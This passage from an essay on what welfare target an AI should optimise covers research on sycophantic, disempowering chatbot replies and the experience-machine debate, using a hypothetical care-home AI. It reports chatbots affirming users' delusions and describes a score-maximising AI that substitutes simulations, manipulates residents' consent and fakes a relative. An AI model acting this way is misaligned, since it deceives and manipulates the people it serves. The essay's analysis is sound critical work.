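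- **Reality distortion potential.** The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude told people that they were right about a conspiracy against them, or that they really were prophets.
- **Value judgment distortion potential.** The user hands a moral judgment over to the AI, for instance by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion potential.** The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a lover, and sends Claude's text word for word.

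Sharma and colleagues' measure of disempowerment tracks neither happiness nor capability. They are explicitly concerned with outcomes rather than capacities, so a man who could have written his own love letter still counts as disempowered if the one he sent misrepresents him.

Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. The other two forms each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

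To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined another set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. A developer who rewarded a model for thumbs-up ratings alone would risk encouraging such conversations.

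The pattern changed in some conversations where harm had already occurred. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, regretted it and come back to say so. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average where users had already acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, but it stayed above average where they had adopted a false belief.

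The low ratings are partly a product of the method. The classifier often identifies an action as a mistake because the user regrets it, and a person who regrets following Claude's advice is likely to press thumbs-down. The contrast is still informative, because approval ratings can reflect a harm only after the user has felt it and traced it back to the chatbot. Users who still believe a falsehood haven't reached that point, and most of those who adopted one went on believing it.

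Sharma and colleagues caution that the ratings are limited evidence. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something other than the worrying part. There is no record of how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users also chose whether to rate, the classifiers make mistakes, and the data cover only one company's chatbot. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the rates may have changed.

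A high rating for "potential" may also reflect good help. In one of the researchers' synthetic examples, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day asks the AI to "just decide" what to do. One answer tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation best, and asks what sounds doable. The researchers' grader classified the first answer as disempowering, but their preference model scored it 0.838, against −0.139 for the second. Plenty of hungry, tired people would also prefer the first answer, without being harmed by it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

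The researchers also tested whether a preference model passes the bias in users' clicks on to the assistant. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a standard preference model pick the best answer from increasingly large batches. If the preference model favored disempowerment, disempowering answers should have won more often as the batches grew, but their share hardly changed. So this preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not amplify the problem as the raw clicks would suggest, but it did not correct it either.

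### Advice without lasting benefit

None of this shows how people felt weeks later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants to find out, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to groups, and each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with varying instructions to the chatbot. A control group talked about hobbies.

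Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice about trivial things. To measure well-being, the researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, social life and more into a single score. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the groups had no detectable difference in scores, and both were roughly back where they had started.

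The two groups gave indistinguishable answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. People who had followed advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details made people slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%). It also left them slightly better off than people who got impersonal advice, but no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

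The trial had no group that did without a chatbot, so it compares two uses of AI and can't show whether either is better than a walk or a phone call. It also relied on participants' reports that they had followed the advice, and a later experiment gives reason for caution about those reports. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to make a donation decision with real stakes after talking to a chatbot, to another person or to nobody. Participants found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet their donations did not differ. This suggests that people may approve of advice without acting on it. The British trial suggests that even when they do act on it, the benefit may not last.

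### Would a better measure of happiness have caught the harm?

Companies trained AI to please people, and the people ended up flattered, sometimes deluded, and no happier. This is weak evidence against hedonic targets, which would rely on the same kind of questionnaire that researchers used to measure well-being in Luettgau's study. Only by asking participants how they felt did the researchers learn that the advice had no lasting benefit.

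Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report that most people who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood. Over three weeks of such conversations, users became less satisfied with their real-world social lives. An AI that scored its conversations by user approval would have counted them as a success and missed this decline.

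*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank with each session and people's psychosocial health did not improve. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. This evidence is weaker because only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey, and people whose lives are getting worse may turn to companions for that reason.

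These studies show a gap between users' approval and how they fare later. They don't show that a good long-run measure of happiness would fail, because none involved training an AI on one. A defender of happiness as the target can argue that the companies chose the wrong measure and took it too early.

Those are separate complaints, and an experiment should separate them. Researchers could train four versions of the same assistant, each on a different rating:

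| | Straight after the conversation | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| **The user rates the answer** | Approval, as with thumbs-up clicks | Hindsight about the advice |
| **The user rates her own life** | Mood after the conversation | Long-run reported happiness |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That could belong in either cell of the right-hand column, depending on whether it means satisfaction with ChatGPT or with life. The closest existing experiment is in *RLHS* (2025), which showed evaluators simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before asking them to rate it. Training on these ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. This suggests that delaying the rating helps, at least where a simulation can predict the consequences. The experiment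 did not test what would happen if people rated their lives instead of the advice.

In the full experiment, thousands of volunteers would each use one randomly assigned version for at least three months. The researchers would then compare the versions on outcomes that none of the four ratings measures. They could check whether users had lost friends or money, whether they had come to believe false things, and whether they could still manage a difficult conversation without the assistant. They should also ask users' friends and relatives how they themselves are doing, since a flattered user may be content while the people close to them are not.

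If the version trained on approval does badly on these checks and the version trained on long-run happiness does well, the fault lay in what the companies measured and when, and happiness remains a viable target. If the long-run version produces high happiness ratings while users lose their friends, the target looks much worse. A hedonist could still reply that these people are happy. To test that claim, the researchers would need a second measure of happiness that was not used in training, such as interviews or reports at random moments of the day. If that measure is low, the AI has learned to raise the rating without making people happier. If it is high, the only remaining disagreement is about what welfare is.

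Training an assistant on users' long-term well-being would be much harder than training it on their immediate approval. A user who has 200 conversations in three months can give 200 immediate ratings but only one answer about how her life has gone, and that answer doesn't show which conversations helped. Anderson and colleagues, who want companies to offer an optional mode built around long-term well-being, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. Later outcomes also provide fewer and noisier data, and training tends to favor whatever signal is plentiful. Developers could train a model to predict the three-month answer from the conversations and use its predictions as the reward, but the assistant would then be maximizing a prediction of a report of happiness, which adds another possible source of error.

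The researchers should therefore also vary how strongly each version optimizes its score. They could let each version pick the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 possible answers and see whether results on the independent checks keep improving along with the score. If the long-run happiness version does well on those checks when choosing from 4 answers but worse when choosing from 64, a trial with only 4 would have given the owners of the care home false confidence.

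## The experience machine as an argument against hedonic targets

If an assistant's users score as happy on every measure while losing their friends, we can't determine whether it has served them well by collecting more data. The answer depends on whether anything besides experience makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have debated this question for fifty years using a thought experiment called the experience machine, and for most of that time the great majority thought it refuted hedonism.

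### Nozick's two versions

*The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a tank in which you float with electrodes attached to your brain. Neuropsychologists can make you think and feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, and when they end you come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. In the tank, you believe it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and he expects you to refuse.

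Nozick suggests three reasons for refusing to plug in. We want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Finally, the tank confines us to a world that people have made. He then imagines two further machines that might overcome such objections. A "transformation machine" would first turn you into whoever you wanted to be, and a "result machine" would bring about in the world whatever you would have brought about yourself. He thinks we would still object, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

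The version in *The Examined Life* (1989) removes some distractions by stipulating that you enter for the rest of your life, that you forget you entered, and that trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines. Nozick adds a case without technology. Few parents would want their child to be a contented artist whose critics laugh at him in private and whose wife is secretly unfaithful, even if he never found out.

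The machine is a harder test for our intuitions than the electrodes and the drip, because it doesn't stupefy anyone. As far as Ruth could tell, she would be walking along the seafront with her sister, and she could have bad days if she wanted them. Someone who objects to the drip only because it leaves people in a stupor would therefore have no objection to the machine.

### From a refusal to a theory of welfare

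Most people's refusal to plug in does not prove that refusing is good for them. Most people value wealth, and it doesn't follow that anyone who is indifferent to wealth is making a mistake. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out in detail. In slightly condensed form, it goes like this:

1. As far as experience is concerned, life in the machine would be much better than life outside it.
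2. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to these people in itself.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people in itself is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only the pleasure and pain a person feels are good or bad for her in themselves.
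6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

The first premise is part of the story, and the second is a claim about people that researchers can check. The fifth is close to a definition, although the philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when we take it in something true. An AI with Feldman's theory as its target would have to track both what is true and how people feel, so its target would not be purely hedonic.

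Most of the philosophical problems are with the third and fourth premises. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that people want things besides their own welfare. She would refuse the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence about her welfare. On the fourth premise, the philosopher Roger Crisp offers a rival explanation from evolution. Early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who cared about real accomplishment hunted better, so we might have inherited these concerns even if pleasure were the only good.

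*The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) argues that Nozick never needed a premise about what people would choose. On this reading, the question about plugging in only helps us notice something we already find obvious, that life in the machine would not be the best life for a person. Hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. This shorter argument avoids Hawkins's point, but it rests entirely on one intuition, and Crisp's explanation can be applied to that intuition too. Bramble replies that we need some intuitions to think about welfare at all, and that critics should explain which ones to trust. That demand is fair, since evolution presumably also helped shape our conviction that pleasure is good.

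### What people say they would choose

The second premise looked safe until philosophers began testing it with surveys. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But he also asked for their reasons, and about a third of those who refused had not accepted the terms of the story. Some worried, for instance, that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason to refuse.

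Weijers then tried to remove possible distortions in people's answers, especially status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In his new scenario, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one to stay in, he won't remember choosing, and the machine always works. Weijers asked students to ignore everyone else and say which would be best for Boris. About 55% chose the machine.

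That is roughly 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of those points to cleaning up the story while leaving the choice with the reader, another 12 to making the choice for a stranger, and a further 12 to having the stranger start out half in the machine.

Felipe De Brigard, another philosopher, had already reversed the choice. In his version, a visitor tells you that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine because somebody connected you by mistake, and asks whether you want to leave. In one vignette, 24 students learned that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and three of them (13%) wanted to go back. People often cite the 13% from this single vignette as the share who would choose reality, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents it as the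 result for the reversed machine in general.

The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for two other vignettes. When the visitor said nothing about the students' real lives, 54% chose to leave the machine. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to leave. In a fourth vignette, where the visitor said only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

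| What the participants considered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 offer (Weijers) | 16% |
| Boris, already half in (Weijers) | 55% |
| Already inside, nothing said about real life (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Already inside, real life is in prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already inside, real life is in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Already inside, real life is quite different (De Brigard) | 59% |

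These groups were small and consisted of students, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. The Monaco result is still the most instructive in the table. Half of those students turned down a real life that would presumably have been very pleasant. That counts against the idea that people value pleasure as much as it counts against the idea that they value reality. They seem to have been attached to the life they had and to the people in it.

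Weijers tested this attachment with 140 American online workers. He offered each a place in a machine that served only one person and contained enhanced versions of their favorite people, and 42% said they should accept. The share rose to 68% among another 101 people, who got the same offer but were told that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own. Some of what looks like attachment to reality is therefore attachment to particular people in it. That still isn't a preference for pleasant experience, since the machine would have supplied convincing copies of those people in either case.

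Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it still sees her real sister, but she gives up having feelings that suit her situation. Such a pill is also much closer to what the care home's AI could order from the pharmacy, so the owners can't count on people's horror of the machine's tank to protect the residents from it.

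Guido Löhr presented several versions of the experience machine to professional philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers' answers were inconsistent across versions, and only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario or added to them, such as one philosopher's reason that his girlfriend would be sad.

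The second premise is therefore false as it stands, since a vast majority no longer chooses reality once the story is cleaned up. But Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts. The machine in the Boris story is vastly more enjoyable than his real life, so a convinced hedonist would choose it, yet about 45% of the students did not. Those who did choose it may also have thought that reality matters. Suppose Boris's pleasure would be worth 9 in the machine and 5 outside, and that contact with reality is worth a further 2. The machine is then the better choice, by 9 to 7, even though reality has value.

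### Two lives that feel the same

Crisp, though he defends hedonism, described a better way to test whether reality has value, which is to hold pleasure constant. One person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, loves and is loved. A second person has exactly the same experiences from birth to death in a machine. According to hedonism, their lives are equally good. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, builds an argument on this comparison. Nobody has to choose anything or leave a familiar life, so we can judge directly how well each life went without the influence of status quo bias. Lin concludes that the case gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not rule it out.

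In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) tested a comparison of this kind on 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the Boris story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in either life. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or still believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

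Rowland offered only two boxes, with none for hedonists, who would say it makes no difference what Boris does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. If many people had been indifferent, we would also expect them to have split about evenly between the two boxes.

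A more serious worry is that people's answers may not be about welfare. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer note that a person who really makes discoveries contributes something to the world, and her counterpart in the machine does not. We may morally admire the first life and mistake that admiration for a judgment about how good it was for her. Rowland told people to ignore the effects on others, but Löhr's philosopher with the girlfriend shows that people don't always manage to. A cleaner test would compare two hermits who affect nobody, one tending a real garden and the other a simulated one. Many people would probably still prefer the real garden, though perhaps fewer than 90%.

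Weijers and Nicholls raise a different objection, which they call the "freebie" problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and only one is real, people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Even a person who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real life, because reality might matter too. Her choice shows only that she is not completely certain. To find out how much people care about reality, researchers have to make the real life less pleasant. Weijers and Nicholls propose describing one person who spent a very happy life in a machine and another who spent a slightly happy life in reality, and asking people to rate each from 1 to 10.

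This is a convincing criticism of Rowland's evidence, but it is also an excellent argument against giving an AI a purely hedonic target. Suppose the care home's AI can give Ruth lunch with her sister or a perfect simulation of it, and she would rate the day 8 either way. The owners may be nearly certain that hedonism is true and still want her to have the real lunch, because they think it might be better for her and can't be worse. A hedonic target gives the AI no reason to prefer the real lunch. If the simulation is one pound cheaper, the AI will choose it and spend the pound on cheering up someone else. For even the smallest saving, it would give up something that almost everyone in Rowland's study picked out as worth having.

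The experiments therefore weaken Nozick's case against hedonism more than the case against hedonic targets. His case succeeds only if reality is good in itself, but a purely hedonic target is a poor choice as long as the owners aren't certain that reality has no value in itself.

### Good for her, and permissible for the AI

Suppose, however, that hedonism is true and the machine would give Ruth the best life. It doesn't follow that the AI may put her in it. Hedonism as a theory of welfare describes what is good for a person but doesn't settle who may impose that good on her. A surgeon who performs a beneficial operation on a woman who has refused it wrongs her, even if everything goes well. Bramble mentions the case of a person whom somebody else plugs in while she sleeps. She never agreed to it, so she has no decision to forget, and she wakes up believing that it's an ordinary day. One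 can hold both that she is now better off than ever and that plugging her in was an outrage.

Hedonistic utilitarians can't appeal to consent in this way, since they would judge the AI by the pleasure it produces. They can value consent because people usually know what they enjoy and because everyone would be frightened if they might be plugged in overnight. But an AI that plugged people in secretly would frighten nobody. A utilitarian's usual reason for staying out of the machine herself is that she can do more good outside by helping others, and this would no longer apply if an AI ran the machines and looked after everyone else. Consent can protect Ruth from such a system only if it is a limit on what the AI may do, separate from the score the AI is trying to raise.

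Even if hedonism is true, the possibility of error is also a reason against entering the machine, although a weaker one than one might hope. Say that Ruth's present life is worth 6 to her, a working machine is worth 10, and a machine that has gone wrong without anyone noticing is worth −10. Then the machine is worth choosing as long as the chance of failure is below 20%, and a competent AI could surely keep it lower than that. But people outside can't easily tell a working machine from a broken one, since Ruth has forgotten they exist and can't complain to them. If the AI installs the same machine for a whole country, the same hidden fault affects everyone at once. Nozick's two-year terms would help by limiting how long an undetected failure can last and by making entry reversible, unlike the lifelong version.

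In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis asked participants about a machine that supplies constant pure pleasure, with no simulated world, and a future in which every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. The result is hard to interpret as evidence about welfare, because a question about everyone's future invites moral judgments as well as judgments about what is good for each person. But setting an AI's target also involves a moral judgment about everyone's future, so Inglis's question fits the AI case better than Nozick's does.

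### The people who would say yes

In these experiments, between 16% and 42% of people would accept the machine when it is offered to them personally and their families stay outside. A target that ruled the machine out entirely would override their choice. According to a desire theory of welfare, at least some of them would be better off inside because they would get what they want. Nozick would disagree, because he holds that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. He does not object to temporary use, however, and says it might even teach people something.

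The natural policy is to let people who accept enter for limited terms and leave everyone else alone, but this works only if the AI gains nothing from their acceptance. In the Weijers survey, people who had felt depressed during the previous week were more likely to accept. This could be chance, because Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, but a real link would hardly be surprising. Someone in chronic pain has good reason to want the machine, but better reason to want treatment. An AI rewarded for happiness would compare the cost of the two and might never mention the treatment.

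Acceptance also depends on things the AI controls. Only 13% of De Brigard's students would leave the machine for a prison, so the AI could get more people to enter by making life outside worse. It could also choose the order in which it asks people. If it starts with the residents who are most likely to agree, their families and friends will have less to stay outside for when it asks them. Each person who enters makes the next acceptance more likely, as the rise from 42% to 68% suggests. Eventually everyone will have consented, including people who would have refused if the AI had asked them first.

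### Would a capability target escape the machine?

With a capability target, the AI can't raise Ruth's score just by making her feel that she is walking along the seafront. But it may have to offer her the machine, because plugging in is something she could do and some people value it. This looks harmless so far, since she can say no.

A problem arises when the AI looks for the cheapest way to enlarge her capability set. The minibus can take a dozen residents to one place on a Thursday, while a headset can simulate ten thousand places for each of them, along with careers in opera and politics. If simulated options count, real ones will look like a waste of money, and the AI will again offer a huge number of options that may be worth very little, as with the forty yoghurts.

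Nozick's machine would do badly on a capabilities target even if simulated activities counted in full. Ruth chooses her experiences in advance, and Nozick suggests that she makes no choices once she is connected. Her capability set therefore contains only one life between one two-year break and the next. But Bramble points out that a machine could improve the options a person seems to have and let her choose among them, rather than play a recording. An AI with a hedonic target could use either design, whereas one that maximized capabilities would build Bramble's.

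Whether Bramble's machine gives Ruth a large capability set or almost none depends on which functionings require contact with the world outside. The answer differs from one functioning to the next, and it also depends on whether she is alone in the simulation:

| Functioning | Alone in a simulation | In a virtual world with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Being well fed | No | No |
| Becoming good at chess | Yes | Yes |
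| Writing a novel | Yes, if she composes it herself | Yes, and others can read it |
| Spending time with her sister | No | Yes, if her sister joins her |
| Taking part in town politics | No | Yes, if decisions made there bind the town |

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most developed case for taking the right-hand column seriously. In his book *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are real. A virtual garden is made of data instead of soil, but it is not an illusion, because it affects other things and people can change it. Chalmers thinks that if we discovered we had always lived in a perfect simulation, we should conclude that tables are made of bits, not that there are no tables. Nozick had set aside whether the contents of the machine might be a real world, and Chalmers answers that they can be.

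Chalmers also thinks that Nozick's objections mostly concern features a virtual world need not have. Nozick's machine runs a script for an occupant who is alone and deceived. People in a virtual world can know that it is virtual, meet each other, make their own decisions, and face consequences they did not choose. If two friends quarrel and make up there, the quarrel and the reconciliation are both real. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, similarly points to Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users share their world with other people, so their satisfaction supports Chalmers's shared worlds much better than it supports Nozick's machine.

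If Chalmers is right, the owners of the care home shouldn't write a target that excludes everything virtual. For Ruth, who can't walk, a virtual choir that rehearses with singers in four countries may be one of the best options the AI could offer. His argument doesn't justify replacing her sister with a simulation, though. A virtual garden may be a real thing of its own kind, but a program that imitates Ruth's sister is not her sister, who is still at home and no longer hears from her. Even if the program were conscious and became Ruth's friend, she would still have lost touch with her sister.

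A shared virtual world also leaves Ruth dependent on whoever runs it. She can rehearse with the choir only while the AI keeps the server on, and the AI could close the garden or remove a singer by changing a setting. The AI already controls the minibus and some of the doors, so the difference is one of degree. But the owners can see a locked door and call a taxi, whereas they have no other way into a world that exists only on the AI's computers. If capability means a real opportunity, options the AI can delete so easily should count for less.

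The owners can deal with much of this by wording the target carefully. A convincing imitation of Ruth's sister would satisfy a target based on "conversations Ruth finds meaningful", but would add nothing to a score based on whether Ruth is able to see her sister. An inspector could telephone the sister to check whether the AI had cheated. A hedonic target can't be reworded in this way without scoring something other than happiness. An AI that replaces her sister with a program fully meets a hedonic target as long as Ruth enjoys the conversation.

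## Adaptive preferences: contentment among people with few options

Long deprivation may make a life feel better than it is, much as the experience machine would, but without imaginary technology. Suppose the minibus has no wheelchair lift and Ruth hasn't left the care home for five years. She may stop wanting to go out, and her evening answers may return to what they were when she could. An AI that scores her happiness would then have little reason to buy a lift. Sen built much of his case against happiness as a measure of welfare on people in this position. That case depends partly on a claim about how people respond to hardship, which researchers have since tested with surveys that follow the same people for years.

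### What makes a preference adaptive

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of adaptive preferences in 1983, using the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster meant an unconscious process, in which we relieve the pain of wanting what we can't have by ceasing to want it. Ruth, for example, used to love the seaside, but after a few years without a lift there, she sincerely believes that it is cold and overrated. Elster's definition concerns only how she came to this view. It doesn't require her to be badly off, so it also covers a billionaire who loses an auction for a painting and, without realizing why, comes to dislike it.

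Deliberate adjustment differs from this because the person knows what she is doing. Ruth isn't fooling herself if she accepts that she can't get to the coast and takes up chess because the club meets downstairs. She could also lose interest in the coast through learning. Suppose a friend drives her to the seaside and she no longer wants to go because the wind made her hip ache, rather than because there is no lift. When it's unclear which of these has happened, the owners can install the lift and see whether she starts asking for trips.

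Sen uses the idea more broadly, for people who are content although they are deprived, such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. The philosopher Jessica Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, points out that many such people know they are suffering and work hard to suppress it. They are not obviously fooling themselves, so Elster's definition leaves out some of Sen's central cases. For Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive when someone doesn't want an item on her list of central capabilities because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their desires.

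Serene Khader's 2011 definition of an adaptive preference has three criteria. The preference must conflict with the person's basic flourishing, she must have formed it in circumstances that were bad for her flourishing, and we must think she wouldn't have formed it in good ones. Ruth's disdain for the sea is adaptive by Elster's definition but probably not by Khader's, since people can flourish without the seaside. Khader's definition, but not Elster's, would include a resident's conscious decision to go hungry at night because the staff get angry when she rings.

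### Sen's argument

Sen's argument against measuring welfare by happiness or by satisfied desire can be put in five steps:

1. People who live with deprivation for a long time often cut their desires down to what seems possible and learn to enjoy small things.
2. A person who has done this may be happy and have most of what she wants while she is undernourished, ill and badly housed.
3. If welfare were happiness or the satisfaction of desire, her life would be going well.
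4. Her life is not going well.
5. So welfare is neither happiness nor the satisfaction of desire.

Convinced hedonists will reject the fourth step, as they reject the verdict on the experience machine. They can add that their theory still recommends feeding this woman and finding her a doctor, because hunger hurts and illness will deprive her of years she would have enjoyed. This is a good reply for food and medicine, but a weaker one for education or the vote, which she may never miss and which may not make her happier once she has them.

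The second step is ambiguous in a way that matters more for an AI. The woman may feel content, or she may only say she does. In a passage Begon quotes, Sen writes that such people "manage to suppress intense suffering", which hardly sounds like contentment. If she only says she is content, a hedonist can accept everything Sen observes and reply that the questionnaire mismeasured her happiness. So Sen needs her contentment to be real to refute hedonism as a theory. His case against giving an AI a hedonic target works either way, because the AI has only her answers.

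When people adapt to a deprivation, ending it adds less to the total of the residents' answers the longer it has lasted. Suppose 30 residents use wheelchairs and the AI can afford either a lift for the minibus or a better coffee machine. In the first month without outings, the 30 answer 5 each evening instead of their usual 7, so a lift would add 60 points. Five years later they answer 6.9, and a lift would add only 3. The coffee machine would raise all 100 residents' answers by 0.05, adding 5 points, so the AI buys the coffee machine.

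A single hypothetical person who is deprived but content is enough to challenge a theory that equates welfare with happiness, but the argument against telling an AI to promote happiness depends on how often and how much people adapt to deprivation.

### Poverty and disability in long-run surveys

Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to Pomona College course notes that quote Nussbaum's account, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows there tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. These people were rating their health rather than their happiness, and a woman can more easily be wrong about whether she is ill than about whether she feels content. The survey also compares different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone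 adapted.

To see adaptation, researchers have to question the same people year after year. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used a German survey in which almost 54,000 people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They compared each person's answers before and after falling into poverty, so that lasting differences in cheerfulness between people would not affect the results.

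Satisfaction stayed about 0.2 to 0.3 points below its earlier level whether the person had become poor within the past year or four years before. If people adapted, the drop should have shrunk over that time. Women who had been poor for five years or more recovered somewhat, but the recovery came from women who were at least 60 when they became poor, and widowhood may explain it. People further below the poverty line were also less satisfied, but adjusting for the depth of poverty did not change the pattern over time.

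This is good evidence against the idea that people simply get used to being poor, and a happiness score would have reflected these people's poverty for as long as it lasted. But it doesn't test Sen's claim very directly. To measure a change, Clark and colleagues needed answers from before people became poor, so their analysis of adaptation leaves out everyone who was already poor when first surveyed, including anyone who had been poor since birth. Those are the people most like Sen's beggar. Poverty in Germany is also much milder than the hunger Sen described.

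The drop in satisfaction lasts, which should reassure defenders of the hedonic target, but its small size should worry them more. On average, people lost over 40% of their real income when they became poor, yet their satisfaction fell by a fraction of a point on an 11-point scale. Money may matter less to people than we assume, or they may have done most of their adapting in the months before the first interview. A yearly survey can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, an AI that compared the cost of ending someone's poverty with the resulting gain in satisfaction might find cheaper ways to produce the same gain.

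Disability is the other hardship that researchers have studied closely. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the disabled participants in a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues were significantly less satisfied than the comparison group, and that the samples were tiny. Many writers nevertheless cite the study as proof that people with paraplegia are as happy as anyone else.

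Oswald and Powdthavee used a British survey that measures life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. They looked at people too disabled to work, and called the disability severe if it also prevented at least one ordinary activity, such as climbing stairs or dressing. Moderate disability at first lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points, but after three years of disability the loss was about 0.2. For severe disability, the loss fell from 0.6 to about 0.4. Adaptation therefore restored roughly 50% of the lost satisfaction in moderate cases and a little over 30% in severe ones.

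These figures depend heavily on the statistical method, which compares each person only with herself at other times. When Oswald and Powdthavee used models that also draw on differences between people, the adaptation disappeared. The psychologist Richard Lucas, who analyzed the same surveys with methods closer to these models, concluded that there was essentially no adaptation to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the disagreement. When they restricted their analysis to people who had answered in every wave, their estimates of adaptation rose to more than 60% for severe disability and possibly to complete adaptation for moderate disability.

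Scores can also recover without adaptation in Elster's or Sen's sense. Oswald and Powdthavee mention that a person who goes blind may learn Braille and feel better by the next survey. She has regained the ability to read rather than lowered her expectations, so a happiness target and a capability target should both count the change as an improvement. Scores may also rise because people use the scale differently, answering 7 to mean that their life is good for someone in their condition. Oswald and Powdthavee doubt that this explains much, since a separate measure of psychological distress also shows a recovery.

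David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies in 2009 and found only "limited support for the adaptation argument", which still seems fair. People who become poor in a rich country continue to mind being poor, while people who become disabled may recover some of their lost satisfaction. Sen's argument depends mainly on people who have been poor all their lives and are content, and they are the hardest group to study with these methods.

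### More options and less reported happiness

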